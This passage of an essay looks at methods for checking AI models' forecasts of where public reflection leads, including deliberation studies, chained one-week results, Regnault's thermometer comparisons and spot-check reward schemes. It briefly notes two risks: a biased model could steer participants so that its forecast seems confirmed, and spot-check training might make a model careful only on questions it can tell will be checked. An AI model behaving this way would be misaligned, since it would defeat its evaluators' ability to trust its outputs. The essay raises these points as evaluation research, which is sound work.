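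Having people discuss an issue with a model might be cheaper than having them discuss it with each other. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports such conversations with 4,088 Americans on 65 policy proposals. Participants' views tended to shift in the same directions as in earlier deliberative polls, but unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. These are real changes of mind, so they could serve as anchors. However, they are a poor test of the model that took part, because a model with a biased forecast of where reflection leads could nudge people in that direction, and the resulting shifts would appear to confirm the forecast.

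### Carrying shallow evidence deeper

Consistency can sometimes let an anchor test predictions it doesn't directly measure. Suppose that how a public changes in the next week depends only on its present state, and in the same way every week. The rule about successive stages then turns one-week results into long-term ones. If assemblies show that a public at 56% support moves to 60% in a week, one at 60% moves to 63%, and one at 63% moves to 65.25%, then the first public would reach 65.25% in three weeks, and no three-week assembly is needed to establish this. With enough different starting points, the chain can be followed to the level where support settles, which in this example is 72%. A model that matched all the one-week results and passed the stage check would have to predict 72% too.

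This works only if the same law of change holds throughout and researchers have data from every state the public passes through. As in the stage check, a "state" has to include everything that affects the next step. A public that is 70% in favour of a ban because of last month's food scandal is not in the same state as one that reached 70% through a year of argument. The states reached after very long reflection may include arguments nobody has made yet, and researchers can't study those states because no public is in one today.

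Small errors can also build up along the chain. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round of a simulation starts from the previous round's slightly wrong result. The more strongly reflection pulls people towards its end point, the less serious this drift is. In the example, a public closes a quarter of the remaining distance each week. If the model adds 1 point too many every week, it ends up only 1/0.25 = 4 points too high. If the public instead closed just 1% of the distance each week, an error of 0.1 points a week would lead to a final error of 0.1/0.01 = 10 points. By the formula for sample sizes, a tester would need almost two million people to detect a bias of 0.1 points.

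Even perfect data may not expose a coherent error if they do not cover every state. Let v be the weight that a public gives to the interests of animals, on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose it starts at 2. Two predictors both forecast that v rises at a speed of 1 until it reaches 3. Beyond that, one predicts a speed of 4 − v, which falls to zero at v = 4, and the other predicts (8 − v)/5, which falls to zero at v = 8. Both formulas give a speed of 1 at v = 3, so neither forecast has a sudden change in speed there.

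| Depth of reflection | Predictor that settles at 4 | Predictor that settles at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 3.91 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 4.65 |
| 6 | 3.99 | 6.16 |
| 11 | 4.00 | 7.32 |

Both predictors pass the stage and repetition checks, because each one's next step depends only on v. In the earlier example with end points of 80 and 30, the models disagreed from the start, so early data would have separated them. Here, no study that ends before v reaches 3 can separate the two predictors, however many people take part. A study that went 50% further would find a difference of less than a tenth of a point.

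If a public is already at v = 5, one predictor predicts that v will fall at a speed of 1 and the other predicts that it will rise at a speed of 0.6. A short study of such people could therefore tell the predictors apart without a long wait. Researchers could recruit people whose views are already far from the average, such as those who have worked on animal welfare for years. The difficulty is again deciding what counts as a state. People who arrived at 5 by temperament or upbringing may not respond to new arguments as the general public would if it had reached 5 through reflection.

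### Thermometers without a standard

Physicists had a similar problem when they tried to find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, because they seemed to need a thermometer that they already trusted. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault devised a test that didn't need one, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Regnault assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree even if their makers varied details that ought to make no difference.

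Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had fixed the scale, but differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Regnault found that air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he chose air. Chang calls this consistency check a test of comparability. It was good at ruling out instruments, but it could not show that air expands evenly, because all the air thermometers might have shared the same fault.

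A tester could copy Regnault by training several models with differences that shouldn't affect their forecasts, such as different samples of the same text. If the forecasts agreed where polls and assemblies calibrate them but diverged as reflection got deeper, the deep forecasts would be unreliable. This test works at any depth, but it assumes that reflection has a single result, which may be false if the order of arguments matters. Agreement would also be weaker evidence than it was for Regnault, because the same hot bath heated all his thermometers, whereas the result of very long reflection has not affected any model.

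Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common. In 1913, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of calculating the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas. They relied on phenomena as different as the jittering of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, yet gave roughly the same number. It was hard to think of a mistake that would have distorted all of them equally.

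Outside evidence about reflection might come from assemblies, people who have spent years studying a question, and the history of how opinion changed on matters such as slavery. Assemblies are short, people who study animal ethics for years chose to do so, and historical changes owe something to war, money and law as well as to argument. Agreement among all three would be real evidence, provided that their weaknesses don't all bias them toward the same answer and that researchers don't stop looking for faults once the answers match, as Birge thought those measuring the speed of light had done. History covers the longest span, but it records what earlier publics concluded about earlier questions, and applying it to factory farming means assuming that opinion changes in the same way in both cases.

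### Checking a few answers at random

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. One approach, peer prediction, rewards people according to how their reports compare with other people's. But students who grade one another's essays can all grade by length, agree closely, and collect their rewards without reading anything. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that this problem is unavoidable whenever people can coordinate on something easier than the real task.

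Gao and colleagues considered spot checks, in which a trusted teacher also grades some of the essays. Suppose that careful grading matches the teacher 90% of the time and grading by length 60% of the time, that careful grading takes 1 unit of extra effort, and that a match on a checked essay earns a reward worth 20 units. Careful grading is worthwhile if the chance of a check, multiplied by 20 × 0.30, is more than 1, so the teacher has to check just over one essay in six. They found that rewarding students only for matching the teacher gave stronger guarantees, with fewer checks, than a wide range of schemes that also compared students with each other.

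This depends on having a trusted answer for any essay the teacher might pick, and on students not knowing which ones she will pick. Forecasts of reflection meet neither condition. A tester can never check the deepest ones, and the wording of a question shows which those are. Training with spot checks could therefore make a model careful about shallow questions and leave its deep forecasts as they were. (Labelled easy examples had the same limitation in searches without labels.)

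A spot check can test a forecast about a long process only if somebody is willing to run that process. Researchers could publish a long list of questions, collect forecasts for all of them, and then draw a few at random for panels that meet regularly for five years. Any of a model's five-year forecasts could then be checked, and the model could not predict which.
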